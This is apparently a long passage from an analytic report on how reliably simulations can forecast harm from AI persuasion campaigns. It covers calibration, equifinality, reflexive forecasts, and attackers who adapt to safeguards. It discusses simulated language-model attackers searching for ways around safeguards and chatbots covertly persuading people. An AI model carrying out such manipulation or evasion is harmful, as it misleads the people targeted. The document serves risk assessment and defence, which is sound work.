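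The audit should also be stronger when the agents have more freedom and when the stakes are higher. A threshold for manipulation risk needs the strongest audit by all these criteria, and so does a ranking of safeguards. Using a simulation to find risks worth studying requires only the first level of audit. Ye and colleagues do not say how many formats or language models the strongest audit should include, so a regulator would have to decide that.

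Every method is sensitive to something. The results of traditional agent-based models depend on their starting conditions, and survey results depend on sampling and wording. Ye and colleagues accept this, but point out that other fields have developed procedures for dealing with such sensitivity. Social scientists, for example, repeat an analysis under many reasonable choices and report all the results. Language-model simulations need their own procedures because so many of their inputs are text, whose effects are hard to foresee.

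The reply is convincing but incomplete. Researchers learn something about people when rewording a survey question changes the answers, but if simulated people stop cooperating because their description is a bullet list, researchers have learned about a language model.

Critics can also object that language-model agents are not people, so even robust results would not be evidence about people. Ye and colleagues answer that results that survive an audit deserve more weight than those that do not, even if they remain weaker than evidence from human subjects. That is reasonable, but the extra weight may be small, because an agent that cooperates regardless of what it is told would pass every test of format and still be a poor model of a person.

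### Publishing the sensitivities

Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, argue that modellers should vary everything uncertain in a model at once, including its equations, and publish the results. Such analyses often reveal much more uncertainty than the modellers first stated. When three of them examined projections of how much land farmers will irrigate, the estimates varied more than fivefold.

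Saltelli and colleagues discuss two examples from COVID-19 modelling. Imperial College estimated 510,000 UK deaths without any measures, with a range of 410,000 to 550,000, but the modellers varied only one parameter to get that range. The World Health Organization's figure of up to 190,000 deaths in Africa came from a scenario that raised ten uncertain probabilities by 10 percent each, a choice for which Saltelli and colleagues found no theoretical or empirical basis. Raising every probability by the same percentage treats a well-measured input and a pure guess as equally uncertain, even though it looks cautious.

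They also warn against answering doubts about a model by adding detail to it. To assess a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, the US Department of Energy used a model with 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters. A single variable, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand, which made the size of the model irrelevant. A simulated society with a million language-model agents would have the same problem if nobody knew how readily real people pass on the campaign's messages.

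A developer could publish the range of every input, the reason for each range and the resulting indices. Outsiders could then see whether a favourable estimate depends on, say, an upper limit of 0.05 for p, and ask for evidence for that limit. The developer could still choose ranges that favour its case, so a regulator could let independent assessors set them, as Koessler and colleagues suggest for the separate steps of a risk estimate.

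A sensitivity analysis, like a ranking of safeguards, can be wrong because the model leaves out a mechanism. In the spread example, a million first exposures lead to at most 10 million exposures in total. A single repost by an account with 50 million followers could exceed that, but sampling m between 2 and 10 would not reveal this possibility because the formula assumes that everyone's audience is the same size. A sensitivity analysis also cannot show which parameter values are correct. Data from past campaigns may not show this either, because different combinations of m, p and d can produce the same Y.

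Even when Edeling and colleagues varied 19 of CovidSim's parameters, the predicted distributions did not capture the UK's actual deaths well in either scenario. The simulated epidemic started too slowly in both, and the model clearly predicted too few deaths in the stricter one. Edeling and colleagues concluded that measuring parameter uncertainty is not enough without also examining the model's structure and the choice of scenario.

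## Why fitting past data does not identify the mechanism

When nobody has measured a model's parameters directly, modellers usually calibrate the model by choosing parameter values that make its output match observed data. A developer could calibrate the spread example against a past influence campaign and then use it to predict what a more capable AI system would do. But different mechanisms or parameter values may fit the past campaign equally well, which hydrologists call equifinality, and still lead to very different predictions. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, traces the term to the study of landforms, where similar hills can have quite different histories, so nobody can work out a hill's history from its shape alone.

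### Two fits to one campaign

Suppose investigators establish that a past campaign led to 5 million exposures and 50,000 lasting changes in belief. That is 0.01 lasting changes per exposure, so p × d must equal 0.01. Many pairs of p and d satisfy this, including the two in the table.

| | First fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|
| p (chance that an exposure changes a belief) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| d (share of the changes that last) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
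| Lasting changes per exposure | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Y in the past campaign | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Y if beliefs stop fading (d = 1) | 500,000 | 100,000 |

In the first fit, the campaign changes many minds, but most of them change back. In the second, it changes few minds, but half of the changes last. If a chatbot kept talking to the people it had persuaded, and this stopped their new beliefs from fading, d would rise to 1. Y would then rise tenfold according to the first fit but only twofold according to the second.

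In general, Y rises by a factor of 1/d, but the past campaign shows only the product p × d. Fitting the past data therefore doesn't determine how much Y would rise from the change that AI might bring. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests a d of about 0.14, which would make p about 0.07 and the rise about sevenfold. But this assumes that a belief picked up from a post fades like one formed in a long conversation, which nobody has shown.

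A developer who calibrates with an automatic search could easily miss the problem, because the search returns only the best pair of values. Beven complains that modellers rarely look for good models besides the best one. In hydrology, he adds, the best values generally depend on which period of data the modeller used.

### What more data can settle

Investigators could study any number of campaigns of the same kind and still learn only the product p × d, not the separate values of p and d, even if the data contained no errors. This problem is called structural non-identifiability.

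*Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes a similar problem in a standard model of opinion change, in which people repeatedly average other people's opinions with their own original view. The aim is to work out who influences whom from everyone's first and last opinions. If everyone sticks completely to their original view, opinions never change, and every possible pattern of influence fits the data. If everyone ends up agreeing, infinitely many patterns lead to the same consensus.

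A different kind of data can solve a structural problem. In the spread example, investigators could find p by asking people about their beliefs immediately after exposure. For networks, *Randomized opinion dynamics over networks* (2018) cites evidence that first and last opinions on several topics can be enough to identify who influences whom. This requires fewer topics than people, but the data may still be hard to collect.

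Practical non-identifiability is a milder problem, in which the right kind of data exists but is too scarce or too noisy. Suppose investigators question 20 people just after exposure and find that one has changed their mind. The best estimate of p is then 0.05. But values of 0.02 and 0.10 each make this result about 72 percent as likely as 0.05 does, so investigators can't use the survey to choose between those two fits. If 50 of 1,000 people had changed their minds, the best estimate would still be 0.05, but the other two values would each make the result less than a ten-millionth as likely as 0.05 does, and investigators could reject both fits.

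Even with exact values of p and d, a modeller could get the prediction wrong by using the wrong model structure. Suppose p is 0.02 and d is 0.5, so half of the changes do not last. People may lose the new belief because they forget it or because friends correct them. Repeated conversations with a chatbot might prevent forgetting but not correction by friends. Y would then be 100,000 if forgetting is the cause, but still 50,000 if correction is the cause.

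Adding detail to a model tends to worsen equifinality, the problem that many different models or parameter settings can fit the same data. Beven points out that modellers who want to test more hypotheses have to add processes, and therefore parameters, often without collecting the data to determine them. A simulation with detailed language-model agents can usually match a past campaign in many more ways than a four-term formula can.

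### Why a good match proves little

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, use an example to explain why matching the data does not show that a model is correct. Suppose someone promises to stay at home and work if it rains. Finding them at home and working doesn't show that it is raining, because they may have stayed in for another reason. Likewise, a correct model would match the data, but an incorrect one may match too, for instance because two errors cancel. If a modeller sets p at twice its true value and m at half, Y is still correct, so comparing Y with the data would not reveal either error.

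Setting some data aside for testing rarely helps, because modellers almost always adjust the model again after the test. Oreskes and colleagues point this out and call the result "forced empirical adequacy".

A review of five studies that compared hydrological models' predictions with what later happened found that none of the five models had predicted accurately, though five models are too few to give a failure rate. The models typically failed because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because it had changed in ways they did not expect. In several cases, they had calibrated the model on a short period that did not cover the range of natural conditions. A simulation calibrated on campaigns from before chatbots would have the same weakness.

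Oreskes and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a model of a natural system, but Rykiel (1996) notes that other ecologists and modellers consider validation essential. Part of this dispute is over what "validation" means. Oreskes and colleagues reject the claim that a validated model shows how the world works, but they accept that a model can perform well against observations. Their criticism therefore does not rule out testing whether a model is accurate enough for a stated use. It is harder to say how much such a test shows when the use involves conditions that the data do not cover.

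### True and false news

Research on how news spreads online shows how easily people can read too much into a pattern. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) studied about 126,000 rumours that some 3 million people spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. False news travelled faster and reached more people than true news. The largest 1 percent of false cascades (a cascade is an original post and all its reposts) reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true cascades rarely reached more than 1,000.

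False cascades also differed from true ones in shape, for example in how many steps they ran from the original post. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false cascades of the same size, and nearly all the structural differences disappeared. False cascades had different shapes mainly because they were larger, so the difference in shape does not show that people pass on false news in a different way.

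A small calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose the number of reposts each post causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, which is reasonable if many followers each have a small chance of reposting. A cascade of three posts is either a chain, in which the second post causes the third, or a star, in which the first post causes both others.

Probability of a chain = R² × e^(−3R)

Probability of a star = ½ × R² × e^(−3R)

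Dividing the first by the second cancels R, so two thirds of three-post cascades are chains whatever the value of R. R also cancels for larger cascades, because it affects the probability of every cascade with n posts through the same factor, R^(n−1) × e^(−nR). Raising R produces more large cascades, which tend to be deeper and wider, but the mix of shapes among cascades of equal size stays the same.

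If a simulated campaign matches a real one in size, depth and breadth, the modeller may count this as three successes, although depth and breadth may have followed almost automatically from size.

Juul and Ugander's results are consistent with true and false news spreading by similar mechanisms and differing mainly in basic infectiousness. The results don't prove that the mechanism is shared, or explain why false news is more infectious. Vosoughi and colleagues suggest novelty and emotional reactions, either of which could increase infectiousness. A simulation based on either explanation could match the observed cascades.

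The shape of a cascade can reveal the mechanism behind it when the possible mechanisms differ enough. Juul and Ugander matched cascades of videos, images, news stories and petitions by size and still found structural differences between them. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) examined 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook. Some spread when people tapped a single button, while others, like the ALS Ice Bucket Challenge, required people to make a video and nominate friends to do the same. These ways of passing something on left distinguishable structures. A subtler difference, such as whether people share a post from conviction or from loyalty, might not show in the structure.

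### Recovering a model from its own output

Researchers can measure how serious the problem is by generating data with a model whose parameters they know and then trying to recover those parameters from the data. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (Borile, Lenti and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to one of the simplest and most widely studied models of opinion change. Each simulated person has an opinion between −1 and 1. At every step, two people meet at random. If their opinions differ by no more than a limit, called the confidence bound, each opinion moves towards the other by a fraction of the distance, called the convergence rate. The paper uses a slightly randomised version, in which meetings between people with similar opinions are likely, but not certain, to change those opinions.

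The task was easy because the estimation method was given everyone's starting opinion, a full list of who met whom, and a record of which meetings changed opinions. When only the confidence bound was unknown, the method recovered it almost exactly, with an error of around 0.001 even for ten people. When only the convergence rate was unknown, the estimate was consistently about 10 to 15 percent too high.

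A feedback loop probably causes the estimate of the convergence rate to drift upwards. Only successful meetings provide information about the rate, and they bring opinions closer together, which makes further success more likely. The data are therefore most informative when the rate is high.

When both parameters were unknown, the method worked normally for some true values but not for others. In the bad cases, several pairs of values fitted the data better than their immediate neighbours, and a "flat valley" of nearly equal fits connected them. With little or noisy data, a modeller could settle on any pair of values along it. Borile and colleagues expect these problems to get worse in more complex models and with poorer data, and investigators of a real campaign would have far poorer data.

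Other attempts have gone better. *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces* (2020) tested a method on eight artificial datasets for each of several scenarios. In most scenarios, the method recovered people's opinions closely and classified almost perfectly whether an interaction had drawn two people together or pushed them apart. It did worse in the scenario that ended in consensus, because once everyone agrees, there is little evidence of what each person thought before. In *Simultaneous inference of environmental and interaction forces in collective dynamics* (2026), an algorithm used the movement of simulated opinions over time to choose between several candidate models. It correctly identified that the people were influencing one another and that no outside force was acting on them.

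These results show that recovery is possible when researchers can follow opinions over time and the correct mechanism is among the candidates. Researchers who use artificial data include the correct mechanism themselves, but nobody can guarantee that it is among the candidates for a real society.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The most common remedy is to match several patterns at once, which has sometimes worked extremely well in geophysics. Beven describes a 1968 study in which Frank Press generated five million random models of the Earth's interior and compared them with the planet's mass, its moment of inertia, the travel times of earthquake waves and 97 periods at which the Earth vibrates. Only six models passed every test, three of which were physically implausible, and the standard model of the time failed.

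Matching more patterns does not always help this much. Beven reports that measurements from many points within a river basin have done disappointingly little to reduce equifinality in models of river flow. One difficulty is that conditions vary from place to place, so a model may need extra local parameters to match the extra local data. A new pattern helps only if it depends on a different combination of parameters than the patterns already matched. In the spread example, beliefs measured immediately after exposure would help separate p from d, but the number of lasting changes in a second city would not.

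Before collecting any data, a modeller can calculate a profile likelihood to check which parameters the data could determine. The modeller fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time and plots how well the best fit matches the data. With only the total from the past campaign, the profile for p is flat between 0.02 and 0.10, because for every p in that range some value of d gives the same product. Using the survey of 1,000 people gives the profile a sharp peak at 0.05. A developer would also want Sobol indices, which show how much each parameter affects the output.

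A profile likelihood can show that the data lack the information needed to identify a parameter, but it does not supply that information, and it covers only one model structure at a time. It also requires a formula for the probability of the data at each parameter value. Borile and colleagues had to rewrite their model to obtain one, and modellers who use language-model agents usually have no such formula.

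Experiments that intervene on a single mechanism can also separate rival structures. Friends often share the same things because they have similar tastes, even if neither influences the other. A modeller can match the resulting clusters with a high R or with a network of like-minded friends, but only the high R implies that a campaign would spread far. *Product diffusion through on-demand information-seeking behaviour* points out that observational data generally mix up influence and similar tastes. To separate them, the researchers gave information about a new product to randomly chosen people and used voucher codes to track who adopted it.

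A similar experiment could test the two fits. Researchers could persuade volunteers of something harmless and true, then randomly assign half of them to further conversations with a chatbot. The other half would show how much the belief fades without the chatbot. Comparing the groups would show whether repeated conversations do anything to stop beliefs from fading, as both fits assume. Of these remedies, only an intervention tests the change that the forecast is about, though the result for a harmless claim may not carry over to a political one.

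### Keeping every acceptable fit

If the available data cannot identify one model, the modeller can keep all the acceptable ones. Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE), which Beven and Binley introduced in 1992, is based on this idea. The modeller draws many random sets of parameter values, runs the model with each and rejects every set whose output falls outside stated limits around the observations. The remaining sets all contribute to the forecast, usually with more weight for those that fit better. The modeller can apply the same procedure to rival model structures.

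In the spread example, the developer fixes m at 5 and accepts every pair of p and d in the original ranges that gives a Y within 20 percent of the observed 50,000. If beliefs then stop fading, the accepted pairs predict a Y between 80,000 and 500,000. The developer reports this range instead of a single number from whichever pair the search found first.

The method needs many runs. Press's study used five million, which would cost $25 million with language-model agents, even at Larooij and Törnberg's lower price of $5 a run. A developer would have to search much more sparsely and might miss some of the fits.

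Statisticians have mainly criticised the acceptance rule. The modeller chooses the acceptance limits and the weights instead of deriving them from a statistical model of the errors, so the probability that the resulting range contains the truth is unknown. In the example, if the developer accepts pairs within 50 percent of the observed value instead of 20 percent, the bottom of the predicted range falls from 80,000 to 50,000, which is the regulator's limit.

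Beven replies that formal statistics also relies on choices, but less visible ones. The usual methods assume that the model's structure is correct and that its errors behave like simple measurement errors. When these assumptions are false, the methods can greatly overstate the certainty of their results. Suppose two models fit 1,000 observations and the error variance of one is 1 percent larger. If likelihood depends on the error variance raised to the power −T/2, where T is the number of observations, the slightly worse model is calculated to be about 145 times less likely. The modeller would then discard it, although faulty input data could easily explain the difference. GLUE also allows formal likelihoods where their assumptions hold, but in other cases Beven prefers limits that the modeller has to state openly, so that others can dispute them.

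Beven's reply is a good defence of keeping several models, but it does not say where the limits should be, which he admits is still an open question. He wants modellers to base the limits on the likely errors in the observations, rather than widen the limits until a model passes. In one study of algae in a lake, the modellers had to widen their limits by 50 percent before any version of their simplest model passed. Beven thinks rejecting every model can be more instructive, because it shows that the data or the theory must be wrong.

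A developer under pressure to release a product is unlikely to welcome that result. A regulator could set the limits beforehand, as with the formats for describing agents, and ask how the forecast changes when the limits are tighter or looser.

### Predictions on which all the fits agree

Equifinality matters less when conditions stay the same. If the next campaign uses the same methods on a similar audience, both fits predict another 50,000 lasting changes, so nobody needs to know p and d separately. Beven accepts conventional calibration for real-time forecasting, where forecasters keep correcting the model with new observations and care more about accurate forecasts than about a realistic account of the river.

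Some predictions about new conditions also hold under both fits. If cheaper AI-written text lets a campaign double its first exposures, Y doubles in both. If chatbots stop beliefs from fading, the fits disagree about how much Y rises, but both put it above the limit of 50,000. A regulator could act on that without knowing which fit is right. If the limit were 200,000, one fit would put Y above it and the other below, and the regulator would need to measure p or d first.

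The value of agreement between fits depends on which models are included. If friends correct false beliefs, repeated conversations make no difference and Y stays at 50,000, so with this version included, the fits no longer all predict that the limit would be exceeded. They still predict the same effect from doubling first exposures, but a version in which the campaign has already reached most of the people it can persuade would predict a different one. Before a developer relies on agreement between fits, critics should therefore have a chance to propose a plausible version that also matches the past data but makes a different prediction.

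A modeller who keeps every acceptable fit also assumes that models that matched the past will remain acceptable in the future. Beven lists nine unsolved research problems and thinks the least likely to be solved soon is estimating how parameter values will change as a river basin changes. A developer who forecasts the effect of a new AI system faces the same problem, because the system may change p, d and R all at once.

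## When people and attackers respond to the forecast

A new AI system is not the only thing that can change p, d and R. People may also change their behaviour because of a forecast, or because of the safeguards that follow from it. Three kinds of response are easy to confuse, although a modeller has to deal with each of them differently:

- People react to a published forecast. Someone who reads that a campaign will mislead 100,000 people may become more careful. This is reflexivity, the effect of a forecast on the behaviour it forecasts.
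- People adapt to a new policy, even if nobody has published a forecast. If a platform starts removing fake accounts, its users may come to trust the accounts that remain.
- An attacker looks for whatever a safeguard has missed. If forwarding messages becomes harder, the attacker may stop relying on forwarding.

### Forecasts that come true despite reactions

Suppose a regulator publishes a forecast, f, of the number of lasting changes of belief. The higher the forecast, the more careful people become, so the actual number is 100,000 − 0.5f. A forecast of 100,000 leads to 50,000 changes, so it is twice the actual number. If the regulator had published 50,000 instead, people would have been less careful and the number would have been 75,000. A forecast of 66,667 would be right even though people respond to it, because it solves the equation f = 100,000 − 0.5f.

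Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, investigated when such a forecast exists, and Herbert Simon did the same for election polls that year. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that they proved such a forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and depends continuously on the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. When the forecast is a single number, the outcome cannot be below a forecast at the lower bound or above a forecast at the upper bound, so a continuous outcome must equal the forecast at some point within the bounds.

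The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but Palacio-Vera points out that to find it, the forecaster has to know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. If people in the example react only half as strongly, the outcome is 100,000 − 0.25f. Publishing 66,667 then leads to 83,333 changes, and the correct forecast would have been 80,000. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modelled trade under uncertainty and found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

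Risk thresholds can violate the continuity condition. Suppose a campaign would cause 100,000 lasting changes without safeguards and 30,000 with them, and the regulator requires safeguards whenever the forecast exceeds 50,000. Any forecast above 50,000 then leads to 30,000 changes, and any forecast of 50,000 or less leads to 100,000, so no single forecast can be correct. The regulator could restore continuity by tightening the safeguards gradually as the forecast rises. A simpler solution is to publish two forecasts, one with safeguards and one without, and compare only the second with the threshold.

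Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if published. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy are hermits, and depositors who join a bank run are trackers. If people adopt beliefs they think are popular, a forecast of 20,000 changes of belief might lead to 20,000, and a forecast of 200,000 might lead to 200,000. Either forecast would be accurate, so a record of accuracy would not show that the regulator had chosen the less harmful one.

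### When repeated forecasts settle

A forecaster who does not know how people will react could publish a forecast, observe the outcome and try again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study this process for machine-learning models in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it is the best available model for the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data would not change it.

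Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a unique stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the world reacts, so changing the model by one unit shifts the resulting data by at most ε units. β and γ describe the loss function, which scores the model's errors. β limits how abruptly its slope can change, and γ is its minimum upward curvature. If the forecast is a single number and the loss is the squared error, β equals γ, so the condition is that ε is below 1.

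In the regulator's example, ε is 0.5. If the regulator always publishes the last outcome as the next forecast, the sequence is 100,000, 50,000, 75,000, 62,500, 68,750 and so on, and its distance from 66,667 halves each time. If people react three times as strongly, the outcome is 100,000 − 1.5f, with a minimum of zero. A forecast of 40,000 would be correct, but a regulator who starts at 100,000 will alternate between 100,000 and zero forever. A correct forecast can therefore exist even when repeated correction never reaches it. Grunberg and Modigliani made this point in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) against the philosopher Roger Buck, who had read their theorem as requiring repeated corrections to converge.

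Repeatedly correcting a forecast works poorly for large influence campaigns in any case, because each round requires a campaign whose effects someone has measured, and there may be few of these. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that using the same model at two different times would produce the same data. That is unlikely if people become more sceptical between campaigns or attackers learn from the last one.

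A stable forecast isn't necessarily the most useful one either. The exaggerated forecast of 100,000 led to 16,667 fewer lasting changes than the accurate forecast of 66,667 would have. A regulator might therefore be tempted to exaggerate, though people would probably stop believing its forecasts after a few false alarms. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar conflict in machine learning, including a case where methods that search for stable models converge on the one with the greatest loss.

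### The Lucas critique

A regulator can avoid public reactions to a forecast by keeping it confidential, but people will notice if it then changes a policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that people's reactions to policy changes undermined the way governments used economic models. Economists estimated how people had behaved in the past and then simulated new policies as if that behaviour would continue. But people's decisions depend on what they expect, and a new policy changes what it makes sense to expect.

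In Lucas's best-known example, sellers who see the price of their own goods rise cannot immediately tell whether demand for those goods has grown or all prices are rising, so they produce somewhat more. In past data, output is therefore higher when inflation is high. If a government tries to exploit this by keeping inflation permanently higher, sellers come to expect it and the extra output disappears. A model fitted to those data could describe the past well and still be wrong about the policy, so Lucas concluded that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can compare policies.

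The same can happen with a safeguard against manipulation. Suppose a platform removes half of a campaign's first exposures. A simulation that keeps p at 0.05 predicts that Y will fall from 50,000 to 25,000. But if users hear about the removals and trust the remaining posts more, p might rise to 0.07, and Y would fall only to 35,000. Language-model agents could respond to a description of the new policy, but someone would still have to check whether real users respond the same way.

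How much behaviour shifts is an empirical question. Keynesian economists doubted that such shifts explained the rise in inflation and unemployment in the 1970s, and many users may never notice a change in a platform's rules. But a modeller cannot assume that people will adapt slowly. Lucas points out that when a tax increase is explicitly temporary, people immediately change how much of their after-tax income they spend, because they know the tax will end.

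Lucas thinks past data may still help policymakers forecast the effects of a rule if they announce it and everyone understands it, because the data may show how people respond to rules of that kind. Policymakers who want to forecast the response of citizens must therefore "take the latter into their confidence". This is a good argument for publishing thresholds and the safeguards they trigger, but attackers can also read what is published.

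### How a warning destroys its own evidence

Forecasters normally learn from their errors by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but this comparison can mislead when people respond to the forecast. Palacio-Vera notes that an otherwise false prediction may come true because people expected it to, and an otherwise correct one may fail because people acted on it.

Suppose a simulation leads a regulator to warn that a campaign will cause 100,000 lasting changes of belief, and investigators later count 50,000. The simulation may have been right and the warning may have halved the harm, or the simulation may have been wrong by a factor of two and the warning may have done nothing. The count fits both explanations equally well. The British projection of COVID-19 deaths in December 2021 raises the same difficulty. People may have become more careful without new restrictions, so the low number of deaths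 does not show exactly how wrong the models were.

A threshold that triggers safeguards also changes the data people would use to judge it. In the middle case of the spread example, an AI model with p = 0.04 causes 40,000 lasting changes and one with p = 0.08 causes 80,000. Suppose only the second model is above the threshold, and the required safeguards cut its harm by three quarters, to 20,000 changes. The recorded data would then show the more persuasive model doing less harm. A developer who calibrated a simulation on these data without accounting for the safeguards might conclude that persuasiveness is harmless and remove them.

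A regulator is also more likely to discover that a threshold was too lax than that it was too strict. If it wrongly judges a model to be below the threshold, the model is released without extra safeguards and investigators may find the harm. But when a harmless model is wrongly judged to be above the threshold, people credit the safeguards for the absence of harm. After some years, the record could contain several thresholds that were too lax and none that were too strict, even if both errors were equally common.

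A platform could preserve some evidence by introducing a safeguard in randomly chosen regions first and comparing them with the regions still waiting. The comparison would work poorly for messages that cross regions, and the delay would be hard to justify if the expected harm were severe. Investigators could also measure p and R separately instead of counting only Y. If the warning had halved p, trials run before and after it might show the drop.

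### Attackers who look for gaps

An attacker, unlike people who become more careful after a warning, is trying to defeat the regulator. A simulation that keeps the attacker's tactic fixed will therefore tend to understate the harm that remains once a safeguard is in place.

For example, suppose an attacker has the resources for only one of two tactics. The first is the campaign of posts from the spread example, which causes 50,000 lasting changes. The second is a series of private conversations between a chatbot and its targets, which causes 40,000. Safeguard A from the earlier comparison cuts R by 20 percent, which doesn't affect private conversations. Safeguard C, perhaps a public warning, cuts p by 30 percent for both tactics.

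| | Y from posts | Y from conversations | Y if the attacker picks the more harmful tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 50,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Safeguard A | 27,800 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Safeguard C | 35,000 | 28,000 | 35,000 |

A simulation that includes only posts ranks A above C. Once the attacker can switch tactics, C is better, and A removes 20 percent of the harm instead of 44 percent. If the attacker wants to cause as many lasting changes as possible, the harm is the highest Y among the available tactics, which is never less than the Y of one fixed tactic. The argument is weaker if the attacker has another aim, such as making money, because the most profitable tactic may change fewer beliefs.

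Game models include the attacker's choice explicitly. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy, and the other observes it and chooses its best response. Perdomo and colleagues apply this to credit scoring. A simulated bank publishes a rule for judging applicants, who can then change some of their characteristics, such as how many credit lines they have open. Each applicant weighs the benefit of a better score against the effort of making the change. If applicants react weakly enough, a bank that keeps retraining its rule ends up with one close to the best it could have chosen in advance.

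According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), the main difference between the two approaches is that performative prediction assumes people's responses change smoothly, while strategic models start from what people want. A game model is therefore better suited to an attacker who abruptly switches tactics. It can show that a safeguard would merely push an attacker from posts to conversations, and how much harm would remain. But the modeller has to supply the possible tactics, the resources each one takes and the attacker's aims. If the modeller leaves out the tactic a real attacker would choose, the game has the same weakness as a simulation with a fixed attacker.

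A simulated attacker might find tactics that nobody listed. The modeller could tell a language-model agent to spread a belief despite the safeguards and let it try different messages, targets and timings over many runs. If a tactic works, researchers can test it outside the simulation. However, it may work only because of a quirk in the simulated people, such as their sensitivity to formatting.

A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. The simulated attacker may have had too few attempts, or the simulation may not have allowed the relevant action. Real attackers could spend months on the problem and use AI systems that did not exist when the developer ran the test. A developer can therefore use simulated attackers to show that a safeguard has a weakness, but not that it has none. Modellers can instead consider how attackers might later adapt when choosing safeguards.

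### Whether people become harder to persuade

A simulation can also overstate harm by leaving out social defences. People may learn to distrust AI persuaders, platforms may warn users, and opponents may argue back. Google's security recommendation for manipulation relies on such defences, so evidence about their strength matters.

Telling people that a message came from an AI system seems to do little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label naming an AI or human author, 94.6 percent believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on attitudes or on intentions to share the message. In the spread example, such labels would reduce neither p nor R. Earlier results are mixed. The survey *Persuasion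 with Large Language Models* (2024) cites one experiment in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written much less persuasive, and another in which disclosure mattered little if the messages suited the reader's personality.

Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them reduces its influence much more than telling them only that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested both kinds of disclosure. Attitudes shifted by about 13 points whether or not participants knew they were talking to an AI system, but by only 6.3 points if they also knew its purpose. Those participants also argued back more and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. If p fell by the same proportion, Y would drop from 50,000 to about 24,000 in the middle case. Disclosure could have a larger effect in practice, because real targets can ignore the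 chatbot.

A covert campaign will not announce its purpose, but a general warning does not require the attacker's cooperation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 participants, some of whom read a warning about AI persuasion before talking to a chatbot about politics. The warning gave some protection. But participants read it as part of the study, and a public warning that people saw weeks earlier may do less.

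Some evidence suggests that people also learn from experience. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants answered ten quiz questions while a persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer. Compliance with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, began about 13 percentage points higher than compliance with human persuaders, but fell by about one point per question. Compliance with human persuaders did not change significantly. The decline was significant only when the model argued for wrong answers, which suggests that participants were learning to recognise bad advice rather than simply distrusting everything it wrote.

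This is encouraging, but it is far from showing that societies will become immune. The analysis was exploratory, and on that trend Claude would still have been about four points ahead at the tenth question. Participants could also sometimes recognise a wrong answer because they already knew the right one. But someone who reads a false claim about a distant war may never find out it was false, and so may never learn to distrust its source.

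Longer studies would help. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data on 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with the same AI model. After every conversation, participants reported how much their opinion had changed. The data could show whether the reported change shrinks over time, but the result would need careful interpretation. The final sample is less than a third of the 2,644 people who registered, and those who disliked talking to the AI model may have been more likely to drop out. The models were also not instructed to argue for a particular side.

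Human opponents may not adapt quickly enough to be a strong defence. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 elite debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The trial did not test whether they got better at rebutting the AI's arguments, which may be the more important skill.

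A modeller could represent growing resistance by lowering p each time a person meets the campaign. If each exposure reduced p by 10 percent, ten exposures would cause 35 percent fewer changes than the formula predicts. But nobody has measured this rate for real campaigns, or whether resistance to one campaign carries over to the next. Ignoring scepticism makes the forecast too high, and ignoring the attacker's adaptation makes it too low, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. If scepticism halves p and the attacker responds by tripling the first exposures, Y rises from 50,000 to 75,000.

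### Forecasts of what happens if nothing changes

Defenders of simulation can reply that every policy forecast faces these problems. Governments still use forecasts of inflation, traffic and epidemics, even though people respond to them. A forecaster can also make a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if nothing changes. If people then change their behaviour, the condition no longer holds, so the forecast was not wrong.

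This is a good answer to reflexivity in the strict sense. A threshold is supposed to show whether a model needs more safeguards, so the regulator has to estimate the harm without them and doesn't need a number that stays correct after everyone has reacted to it. According to Palacio-Vera, Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the major difficulties of social prediction already arise with private forecasts, which nobody outside can react to.

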